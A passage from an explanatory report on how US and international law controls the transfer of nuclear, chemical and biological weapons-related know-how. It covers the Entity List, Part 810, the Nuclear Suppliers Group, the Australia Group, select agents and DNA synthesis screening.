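BIS often knows more about a customer than the exporter does, and it can act on this knowledge in several ways. The most public is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people who need a licence to receive some or all items under the EAR. To list someone, the government must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that they have been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. According to Katten's *U.S. Bureau Of Industry And Security Amends Export Administration Regulations* (2025), a law firm's note, applications to supply listed parties face a presumption of denial.

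The Entity List and a related list of military end users together name over 3,000 parties, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025). Exporters are strictly liable for supplying these parties without a required licence, so ignorance can reduce a civil penalty but is no defence against one. The lists are much easier to apply than the catch-all rules because the exporter checks a name instead of judging a motive. However, a listed company can set up another company under a new name.

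BIS's Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, extends the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies they own by 50% or more, even if those companies are not listed themselves. BIS suspended the rule that November. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* reports that the suspension was part of a trade truce with China and now runs to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that is legally distinct from its listed owner does not automatically share the owner's restrictions.

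BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, or for sending specified items to a particular customer. For weapons-related exports, BIS can do this only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in one of the catch-all uses. A named senior official must give the notice or direct someone else to give it. Notice can be by telephone, but a written notice must follow within two working days. According to BIS, if the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop them until it gets a licence.

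The letter makes up for what the exporter doesn't know. A manufacturer may have no reason to suspect a customer that intelligence agencies have watched for years, but once BIS has written, the manufacturer's belief no longer matters. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor that has heard nothing might lawfully make the same sale. BIS can also notify everyone by publishing a rule, as it did in October 2022 when it told US persons that they needed a licence for certain work supporting advanced chip production in China. Companies cannot treat silence as approval, because the catch-all rules apply whether or not BIS has written to them.

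A validated end user is a customer that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance. Suppliers can ship approved types of items to its approved sites without a separate licence for each order. In return, the customer must agree to reviews by US officials. BIS also had a version of this scheme for data centres but removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

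### What the customer has to promise

When an export needs a licence, BIS's decision depends partly on the customer's promises. The customer usually describes the end use in writing and agrees not to use the item for weapons. In nuclear, chemical and biological cases, BIS considers what kind of assurances the customer has given. In nuclear cases, it also considers whether the customer has bought things secretly or diverted earlier deliveries, and whether the item suits the stated purpose.

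The customer may also need permission to pass the technology on, because the EAR still apply to it abroad. Even giving it to another user in the same country can require a new licence. For goods on the control list, the seller normally has to put a notice about the authorised destination on the invoice and shipping documents. A buyer who learns a process over the telephone gets no such notice and may forget the restriction.

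Exporters must keep their records for five years. If US officials cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from it before sending it even items that require no licence.

### Four requests for the same know-how

Suppose an American company makes a fermenter on the control list and receives requests for its unpublished production technology. The list gives chemical and biological weapons as a reason for controlling that technology, so BIS's *Export administration regulations* amendments of 2005 require a licence for every destination except the Australia Group countries.

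The first request comes from a vaccine maker in the Netherlands. The Netherlands belongs to the Australia Group, so the country chart has no X for it. The company is not on any restricted list, and a vaccine maker has an obvious use for a fermenter. The exporter can send the files without a licence or further investigation. If the Dutch company later wants to share them with a contractor in Brazil, it will need permission from BIS.

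A decade ago, the exporter would have needed a licence to send the technology to an Indian university. But India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so the chart should now give the same result as for the Netherlands. She still has to check that the university is not on the Entity List, which includes some Indian organisations. She might also wonder why a teaching department wants to manufacture industrial equipment. The university may settle that question by explaining that its engineers are designing a pilot plant with a local manufacturer, but she then has to check the manufacturer too, because it is a second recipient. If she learned that the real user was a weapons laboratory, she would need a licence despite India's membership, and BIS would almost certainly refuse it.

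The trading company is registered in Rotterdam, so the destination is the same as for the vaccine maker, and its name is not on any list. But it manufactures nothing and is vague about who will use the technology. The exporter has to resolve these red flags before she goes ahead. Suppose she finds that two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of it. Under the Affiliates Rule, those shares add up to 50%, so she would need a licence. While the rule is suspended, the ownership alone does not require one. She would still need a licence if the files were going to one of the listed owners, and her findings make that hard to rule out. Her sensible choices are to refuse the sale or apply to BIS for a licence.

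The postdoc is a Brazilian on a work visa at the company's laboratory in Boston. As with the reactor drawing, the company needs a licence before it shows her the files, even if she is trustworthy and has no plans to leave. It can send the same files to the Dutch company's engineers, whom it has never met, without waiting for a licence.

### Judging intent from little evidence

The main objection to this system is that exporters have to judge a customer's intentions with very little evidence. The fermenter company's export manager may have only a website, a signed statement and a few emails to go on, with no access to intelligence reports. She loses a sale if she is too suspicious, but if she goes ahead, BIS may later decide that she ignored a high probability of misuse. A control list is much fairer to her, because she can check it by measuring a vessel and looking up a country.

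But a weapons programme that cannot get a listed item can look for an unlisted substitute, such as a slightly smaller fermenter or general manufacturing advice. If officials tried to list every substitute, they would be licensing ordinary laboratory and factory equipment for every honest buyer. Catch-all controls avoid this by leaving most trade alone until someone has a reason for suspicion.

This is a good reason to have catch-all controls, but it doesn't make them reliable. A careful buyer with a plausible business and complete documents raises no red flags, and an exporter he deceives can send him unlisted know-how without breaking the catch-all rules. The controls probably work best against careless buyers, against sellers who prefer not to ask, and when the government already has information and sends a letter.

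They can also deter legitimate sales, which BIS's licensing figures do not show. An exporter who is unsure about a small order from an unfamiliar university may find it cheaper to refuse than to investigate. The university then has no decision to appeal, because nobody applied for a licence.

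## Nuclear know-how: classified information and approved countries

US law on nuclear weapons information is stricter than the Commerce Department's rules, because it keeps classified information from most Americans as well as from foreigners. Separate rules cover unclassified know-how about reactors and nuclear fuel, and limit which foreigners an American may teach.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls the classified information "Restricted Data". According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. The term excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category.

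Most government secrets become classified when an official decides that disclosure would damage national security. Restricted Data is classified without such a decision, because the definition covers "all data" on these subjects, whoever produced them. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Read literally, the act would apply to a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home, with no clearance and no government documents. In 2001 the Department of Energy ruled that parts of a laser process for enriching uranium were Restricted Data, although a private Australian company, Silex, had developed it. It is less clear whether the government can stop people from publishing what they have worked out for themselves. The government raised that question in 1979 when it sued a magazine in United States v. Progressive.

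The category dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the secrecy rules of the wartime bomb project. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, that act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The part of the definition about producing energy would cover much of what power station operators know, but the government has declassified most information about civil power reactors since the mid-1950s. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to keep the rest under continuous review. Officials can also move information about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite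 its name. They can return weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category when national security requires it, according to CustomsMobile, a private site that reproduces US laws and regulations.

A person can see Restricted Data only with a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a work-related need for the information. The Department of Energy's clearances are called Q and L. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), an executive order issued in May 2025 and published in the Federal Register, directed officials to prioritize these and similar clearances so that nuclear energy technology could spread faster. Foreign governments can receive Restricted Data only under special agreements, the broadest of which is a 1958 agreement with the United Kingdom.

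### Helping a foreign nuclear programme

Most of what civil nuclear engineers know is unclassified, but the Department of Energy controls its transfer under 10 CFR Part 810, a regulation based on section 57 b of the Atomic Energy Act. That section forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material abroad without the Secretary of Energy's authorisation. This covers helping a foreign utility to run an ordinary power station, because uranium-fuelled reactors produce some plutonium, which is a special nuclear material.

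In the regulation's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, "assistance" includes instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. The regulation applies to reactors and their main components, and to most of the nuclear fuel cycle, from the chemical conversion of uranium to the reprocessing of used fuel. It doesn't apply to published information, the results of fundamental research, uranium mining or most work on fusion reactors.

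The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) also excludes from the regulation's controls the parts of a nuclear plant that any coal or gas plant has. An American consultant can advise a foreign utility on its turbines without the department's permission, but needs permission to advise on the reactor's control equipment.

Part 810 has a deemed-export rule much like the Commerce Department's, except that the Department of Energy considers every citizenship a foreign person holds, not only the most recent. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* lets foreign staff at licensed American nuclear plants receive the technology without individual approval if they work for a US employer, have signed a confidentiality agreement and have passed the checks for unescorted access. The employer must report them to the Department of Energy.

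### Listed countries

The Secretary of Energy has given a standing approval, called a general authorisation, for some destinations. The list now has 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). An American company can teach a customer in a listed destination about commercial reactors without asking first, but it must send the department a report within 30 days of starting. The company must confirm in the report that the customer has agreed not to pass the technology on to an unlisted destination without the department's written approval.

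Some countries are approved with conditions. The eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* lists Chile only for activities under one international arrangement. Companies must notify the department ten days before they begin work in Ukraine, because the Ukrainian government does not control part of the country.

Three countries have joined the list since the autumn of 2025. The Federal Register's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore that November. The department did not invite public comments because, it said, the Secretary's decision had already taken effect and comments could not change it. Thailand followed in the spring of 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026), a law firm's note, companies could withdraw pending applications for work there on commercial reactors. A Thai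 engineer who needed individual approval in March to learn this reactor technology no longer needed it by June.

General authorisation never covers the most sensitive subjects, even for close allies. CustomsMobile's *Activities requiring specific authorization* lists them as enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, plutonium fuel, and reactors or accelerator systems designed mainly to produce weapons-usable material. No authorisation permits help that the provider knows, or has reason to know, is meant for a nuclear explosive.

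### When the Secretary must approve

Any activity outside the general authorisation needs a specific one. The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization* requires the Secretary to find that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The Secretary must also get the State Department's agreement and consult Commerce, Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Secretary must consider whether the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the country, the country's standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and whether its civil nuclear material is under international inspection. The Secretary must also consider how much the technology would add to the country's existing capabilities, whether the country could get similar help elsewhere, and any other factor that bears on US political, economic, competitiveness or security interests. The regulation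 assigns no weights to these factors, so two similar applications could lawfully receive different decisions. Congress doesn't review individual authorisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation*, but it does receive an annual report.

A department official first gets a technical review from one of the department's laboratories. The other agencies should then reply within 30 days. Meanwhile, the US embassy asks the recipient's government for written assurances, normally that the technology will serve only peaceful purposes and will not go to anyone else without US consent. The department warns applicants that it can't predict how long a foreign government will take to respond.

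The conditions for enrichment are stricter. The recipient must accept terms that prevent it from copying the plant without permission, and the plant must not produce uranium enriched above 20%. The applicant must show that it will withhold the underlying design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable. Suppliers call this a "black box" arrangement, and if it works, the customer can run the plant but cannot reproduce it. It is probably the clearest example in export control of an attempt to let a customer use a technology without giving it the know-how behind it.

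If an American company wants to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, the employee must give assurances instead of a foreign government. She signs a statement promising never to use the technology for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after leaving the job. The application must also list her education, work experience and every country where she has lived for more than six months, which is much more personal than the information required about a corporate customer. The department has little power to enforce her promise once she returns to her own country.

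The process has long been slow. GAO found that the department missed its 30-day target for initial review on 80 of the 89 applications it processed from 2008 to 2013. The median interagency review took 105 days, and the final stage, which had no target, took 125. The Department of Energy (2021) told Congress that it had cut processing times for approved applications by nearly half since 2016. Specific authorisations still took nine months on average in fiscal year 2020, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021). That is several times as long as BIS takes, though most BIS cases are less sensitive.

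In fiscal 2020 the department closed 30 applications for specific authorisation. It approved 15, denied four and returned one, and the applicants withdrew the other ten. It also reviewed 568 reports on generally authorised activities that year. Most of the trade therefore depends on which countries are on the list, and very little on a judgement about a particular transfer.

The May 2025 executive order requires a decision within 30 days of a complete application and the department's own analysis. The 30 days exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's agreement and the foreign government's assurances, so an application could meet the 30-day limit and still take most of a year.

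### Nuclear cooperation agreements

A "123 agreement" is a nuclear cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States must normally have one with a country before licensing exports of reactors, their major components or nuclear fuel to that country. The partner promises, among other things, not to use what it receives for explosives, to accept inspections, and not to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without US consent. Congress has a period in which to block a new agreement.

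Such an agreement usually doesn't settle whether companies can share know-how, although they sometimes assume it does. Approval under Part 810 is separate. The Secretary can authorise a transfer to a country without an agreement, and did so several times for Saudi Arabia in the late 2010s. An agreement alone also doesn't put a country on the general list. China and Russia both have agreements with the United States, as Morgan Lewis points out, but neither is listed. The list is for countries that have an agreement and raise no other policy or security concern for the US government.

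A country is usually added to the general list after its agreement enters into force. Thailand signed its agreement in January 2025, the agreement entered into force that July, and the Secretary of Energy approved the listing in April 2026. The May 2025 executive order told the State Department to pursue at least 20 more agreements by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029. If it concludes them, the list will probably grow, and the Energy Department will examine fewer transfers individually.

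### The prosecution of Allen Ho

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised US citizen, owned a consulting company called Energy Technology International. He consulted for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company, the largest nuclear power company in China. Prosecutors alleged that between 1997 and 2016 he recruited nuclear engineers in the United States to help the company design and make reactor components, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press article *Nuclear engineer given 2 years*. He had no authorisation from the Department of Energy.

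A grand jury indicted Ho and the Chinese company in April 2016. It charged Ho with conspiring to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, and with conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government. In January 2017 he pleaded guilty to the first charge, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*, and the government agreed to drop the second. He faced up to ten years in prison, but that August a judge sentenced him to 24 months, followed by a year of supervised release, and a $20,000 fine, the Department of Justice announced.

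The offence Ho admitted does not require passing on any secret, although King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* treated the case as spying. Part 810 covers only unclassified know-how, and arranging for experts to advise a foreign company is enough to break it. The customer's country also mattered a great deal. If Ho had found the same consultants for a French reactor company, he would probably have needed only to file reports, because France is on the general list.

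Ho's case also shows that enforcement can come late. According to prosecutors, he had been recruiting for almost two decades before he was indicted. Until 2023 the department had no procedure for fining violators itself, so the government had to choose between a criminal case, a court order and milder steps such as revoking an authorisation. The department can now impose civil penalties. In 2025 the maximum was $127,973 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

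### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

American rules would achieve little if a customer could get the same help from another supplier. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not break it. In 1975 the main supplier states began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines in 1978.

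The group keeps two lists. The "trigger list" covers nuclear material and items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Exporting any of these triggers a requirement for international inspections, known as safeguards. Members added the second list, of dual-use items, in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for a secret weapons programme from ordinary industrial suppliers.

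The guidelines cover technology directly associated with a trigger-list item, and members should examine that technology as strictly as the item itself. Public-domain information and basic scientific research are exempt. Part 810 similarly covers know-how for equipment "especially designed or prepared" for listed nuclear activities.

Since 1992 members have also agreed to supply trigger-list items only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The condition does not apply to the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty or to supplies urgently needed for safety. Before 1992, a country could import an inspected reactor while running a secret plant elsewhere with its own staff, who might have trained on the imported reactor.

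For enrichment and reprocessing, the guidelines originally asked members only to exercise restraint. In 2011 the group added specific criteria, including membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a good inspection record. The US regulation has similar tests for sensitive technology, including whether the recipient country follows the group's guidelines.

The group decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. They do not directly restrict suppliers outside the group, such as the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

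### The exemption for India

The safeguards condition shut India out of most nuclear trade. India had nuclear weapons, but the treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so the group's rules treated India as a country without them. India could have met the condition only by opening its weapons programme to inspection.

In 2005 the United States and India agreed to seek civil nuclear cooperation anyway. Congress changed US law in 2006 to permit a 123 agreement that did not require inspections of all of India's nuclear facilities. In September 2008 the group's 45 members, under strong American pressure, agreed to exempt India from the condition. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, held out until India's foreign minister publicly repeated the country's promise not to test again.

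The exemption lets members supply India's inspected civil plants. In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, place the civil ones under safeguards, continue its halt on testing, and follow the group's export guidelines. It did not have to give up its weapons or stop making material for them. Critics objected that importing fuel for civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that the group was rewarding the country whose test had led to the group's creation. Supporters replied that three decades of exclusion had not disarmed India, that inspectors would now see more of its reactors, and that it had a good record of keeping nuclear technology from spreading to other countries.

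The group exempted only India, by name, at a time when the United States wanted the country as a strategic partner and a market for reactors. The supporters' reasons could have been the basis of a general rule exempting any country outside the treaty that met stated conditions on testing, inspections and exports. Pakistan and Israel, which had also stayed outside the treaty, received no exemption. Without a general rule, nobody had to test Pakistan's eligibility, though its export record would probably have disqualified it under any sensible test.

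The choice of who could have an exemption was therefore political, but the existing rules still strongly affected its terms. India had to make commitments to get a condition waived, and any single member could have blocked the waiver. The waiver also set a precedent that other suppliers could cite. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by a deal it had made before joining the group, though other members disputed this. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China blocked it and called for criteria that would apply to every country outside the treaty.

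The exemption also did not make sharing know-how with India routine. India has had a 123 agreement with the United States since 2008, but in mid-2026 it was still not on the general list, so American companies needed a specific authorisation to teach Indian engineers about reactors. In March 2025 the Department of Energy gave Holtec, an American reactor developer, an authorisation covering its Indian subsidiary and two other named companies.

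## Chemical and biological know-how: permitted purposes, listed agents and registered laboratories

Governments can't restrict chemical and biological know-how as tightly as nuclear know-how, because many more people need it. Few organisations have a reason to enrich uranium, but pesticide makers, drug companies, vaccine plants and university laboratories all work with toxic chemicals or dangerous microbes. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, but no US statute does the same for chemical or biological weapons. Officials can classify particular government research, but classifying everything useful to a weapons programme would mean requiring security clearances across much of the chemical and medical industry.

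The treaties on chemical and biological weapons let people hold dangerous substances for peaceful purposes. A hospital can lawfully hold the same toxin that a terrorist would be committing a crime by holding, so officials have to judge what people intend as well as what they have.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and amounts fit that purpose. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reproduces the list of permitted purposes, which includes industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

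The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have made as weapons, or that are close to being weapons, and that have few other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) use the schedules to decide what to check. The treaty text published by the Parliament of Canada makes clear that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone makes it to poison people.

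The strictest trade rules apply to Schedule 1. If a Swiss laboratory wants a small amount of one of these chemicals from an American supplier to test an antidote, the transfer has to meet several conditions, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

- Both countries must belong to the convention.
- The purpose must be research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective. Industry and farming do not qualify.
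- Both governments must notify the OPCW's secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer.
- Nobody may send the chemical on to a third country.

Each country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes. Since 1999, members have allowed one small exception for medical or diagnostic shipments containing no more than five milligrams of saxitoxin, a toxin that also occurs in shellfish. A government can give notice of these shipments as late as the day of transfer.

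The OPCW's secretariat receives the notice, but only the two governments can refuse the transfer. BIS requires American exporters to give 45 days' notice, which gives the US government time to meet its own deadline.

The membership condition also excludes very few customers. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The US Energy Department's general list of countries for civil reactor know-how is far shorter. The chemical rules depend much more on the buyer's purpose than on their country.

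The schedules list substances and do not mention know-how. If a chemist emails a colleague abroad instructions for making a Schedule 1 chemical, neither government has to notify the OPCW, because no chemical has been transferred. The limits that inspectors check are set in tonnes, so they do not apply to instructions either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans helping anyone to make chemical weapons, and each member must enforce that ban through its own criminal law. The ban does not apply when a chemist shares know-how with a colleague who makes medicines, so only national technology controls determine whether she needs a licence. In the United States, the State Department controls know-how for most Schedule 1 chemicals as technical data under its arms rules, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls it for two toxins on the schedule.

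### A biological treaty without a list or inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. Its members may not make or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention has no schedules and no equivalent of the OPCW.

Because the treaty has no list of agents, its ban covers organisms discovered or designed after it was written, and no government can argue that a microbe is allowed because it is unlisted. The lack of inspectors is a more serious weakness than the lack of a list. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years.

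Inspection would also be harder for biological agents than for chemicals. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. Microbes also multiply, so an inspector who finds a small stock learns little about how much the owner could make. Drug companies also worry that inspectors would see trade secrets.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a binding protocol on verification in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 they set up a working group that has reopened the subject, and its last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, shows that delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft text by late August. They still disagree on issues including whether any verification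 arrangements could be legally binding. Even if the group reaches agreement, the draft only provides for another working group to discuss verification, so inspections will not begin soon.

Richard Guthrie, who wrote those reports, argues that the convention has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from other reasons for avoiding these weapons, such as the danger to the user's own troops.

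The convention has no inspectors, so it depends on each member's national law. Article IV requires members to ban biological weapons on their territory, and the United States has made it a crime to develop or possess them. Export licensing covers the know-how. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that BIS shares this licensing with the State Department, which controls technical data about agents designed or modified for military use. The State Department requires its approval even for exports to Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, which BIS generally exempts.

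A country with weak laws leaves a gap that international inspectors will not find. A foreign buyer could also look for the exporting country with the loosest controls, and the Australia Group exists mainly to prevent that.

### The Australia Group

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the Australia Group's *History*, at least some of the precursors and materials for the Iraqi programme had come through legitimate trade. Several countries responded by controlling exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get round them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985.

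The Australia Group strengthened its controls after a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s. It extended them to biological weapons in the early 1990s. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the group's five common lists, which cover chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists include related technology and software.

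The Australia Group defines technology much as the United States does. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers know-how for listed equipment, pathogens and toxins, whether someone sends it electronically, reads it out over the telephone or teaches it in person. The controls do not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the minimum that an inventor must disclose in a patent application. What counts as basic research is disputed. In 2012, for example, the Dutch government required an export licence for a paper on bird flu.

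Members control technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so one country may require a license for a training course that another does not control. The group also lists items, such as smaller fermenters, that members need not control but are encouraged to warn industry about.

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), member governments should refuse a transfer if persuasive information shows that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapon, or if there is a significant risk of diversion. Officials assessing an application consider the buyer's record, any middlemen, whether the stated use makes sense, whether another government has refused the same buyer, and how well the buyer's country controls its own exports. Each government makes its own final decision.

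The group also has a "no undercut" rule. If Germany refuses to license a listed fermenter for a customer who then orders an equivalent one from a French company, France must consult Germany before approving the sale. Without this rule, a strict government would lose business to its neighbours, and the customer would still get the equipment. France can still approve the sale after the consultation, and the duty to consult ends if Germany's refusal expires or Germany withdraws it.

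The rule probably works less well for know-how than for goods. It applies to "essentially identical" exports, which the group defines as the same agent or chemical, or equipment with similar specifications going to the same customer. The definition does not mention technology. Deciding whether a German training course and a French consulting contract would teach the customer the same thing is much harder than comparing two fermenters. The rule also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, although the group encourages members to share information about them.

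List changes require consensus, and members meet at most twice a year. Each country must then change its own law. In December 2024, for example, BIS adopted several changes from recent meetings, including a new control on machines that make peptides, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*. Brockmann finds that the group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other supplier groups. One likely reason is that Russia is not a member.

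Countries outside the Australia Group can promise to follow its guidelines without joining. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025, according to the chair's statement from the June meeting in Paris (Australia Group, 2026). Many other countries use the group's lists without making that promise, often by copying the European Union's list. The group's influence therefore extends well beyond its members, though countries that only copy the lists have no vote on them.

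### The complaint that the group blocks peaceful trade

Many developing countries object to the group because both treaties promise them access to peaceful technology. Article X of the biological convention and Article XI of the chemical convention commit members to cooperate in peaceful uses. Non-aligned states argued that once a country had joined the chemical convention and accepted its inspections, other members had no right to impose further barriers on its trade. An Indian journal, CBW Magazine (2008), wrote that the group had been searching for legitimacy and a reason to exist since its formation.

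The complaint persists because licensing rules treat members of the same treaties differently. Brazil and Mexico belong to both treaties, but only Mexico belongs to the Australia Group. An American company can therefore send its unpublished fermenter designs to a vaccine maker in Mexico without a licence, but it needs a licence to send them to one in Brazil. The Brazilian company may have done nothing wrong and may never learn why an application took months.

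The group's members reply that they are carrying out the treaties, which also forbid them to help anyone make these weapons. Their guidelines state that the controls are not meant to impede trade that could not contribute to a weapon. The members also argue that exporters are more willing to sell sensitive items when they trust the controls in the buyer's country. Brockmann cites research suggesting that countries have benefited economically from adopting such controls, because suppliers then regard them as safer partners.

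Resolution 1540 helped the Australia Group's case in 2004 by requiring every country to control exports, but it did not require countries to accept a list written by a group they had not joined. China has since taken up the complaint at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained. India, by then a member, abstained all three times, and Kazakhstan voted in favour despite its promise to follow the group's guidelines.

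The reply makes a convincing case that controls are lawful, since a government that is forbidden to assist a weapons programme must be able to refuse a sale. It is weaker on fairness, because the members choose who may join, discuss matters in confidence and judge their own refusals, and a rejected customer cannot appeal to the group. Nobody has good figures on how much peaceful trade the controls prevent. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, importing countries still wanted a way to challenge refusals, and exporting countries still insisted on deciding for themselves.

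### Registered laboratories in the United States

Export controls do not apply when one American obtains a dangerous microbe from another. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession.

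The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. The program is close to being a register of approved recipients, which export control lacks, and it applies to citizens as well as foreigners.

A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent. It tells the programme which agents it wants, where it will keep them, what work it will do and who will have access. It also appoints a "responsible official" to make sure everyone follows the rules. Inspectors check its safety and security. Some experiments need separate approval even in a registered laboratory.

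Each person who will have access also needs approval. The FBI checks for legal disqualifications in a "security risk assessment". These include a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and involvement with terrorism. Citizens of countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are also barred, unless they are permanent US residents. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them for problems.

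When one laboratory wants an agent from another, the programme must authorise the transfer before the sender ships anything. The receiving laboratory must be registered for that agent, and it must confirm receipt within two working days. If the recipient is abroad, the sender may need an export licence too.

This system goes much further than a deemed-export rule, because even American citizens and green-card holders need FBI clearance to handle a select agent. However, the programme covers only the agents and some of their genetic material, not knowledge about them. An approved scientist can teach an unapproved American what she knows about a pathogen, as long as he has no access to it. She also keeps her skills if she leaves and the laboratory cancels her access.

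Background checks also have a limited ability to predict what someone will do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access through his job. The FBI's checks began only after the attack, but a check for past convictions would probably not have stopped him. Approving users can keep out people like Harris and leave a record of who held what, but it is much less reliable against a trusted insider.

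### DNA synthesis screening

The select agent rules rest on the assumption that a laboratory obtains a pathogen from someone who already has it. Companies can now make DNA from a sequence that a customer sends. Scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses, and publication puts those sequences outside export control.

DNA synthesis screening controls the step at which genetic information becomes physical material, while leaving the information itself unrestricted. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the synthesis company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Many large companies already do this voluntarily, but they compete with others that save money by not screening.

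In the United States, rules on buying synthetic DNA have so far worked through research funding. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which scientists with federal life sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed its screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

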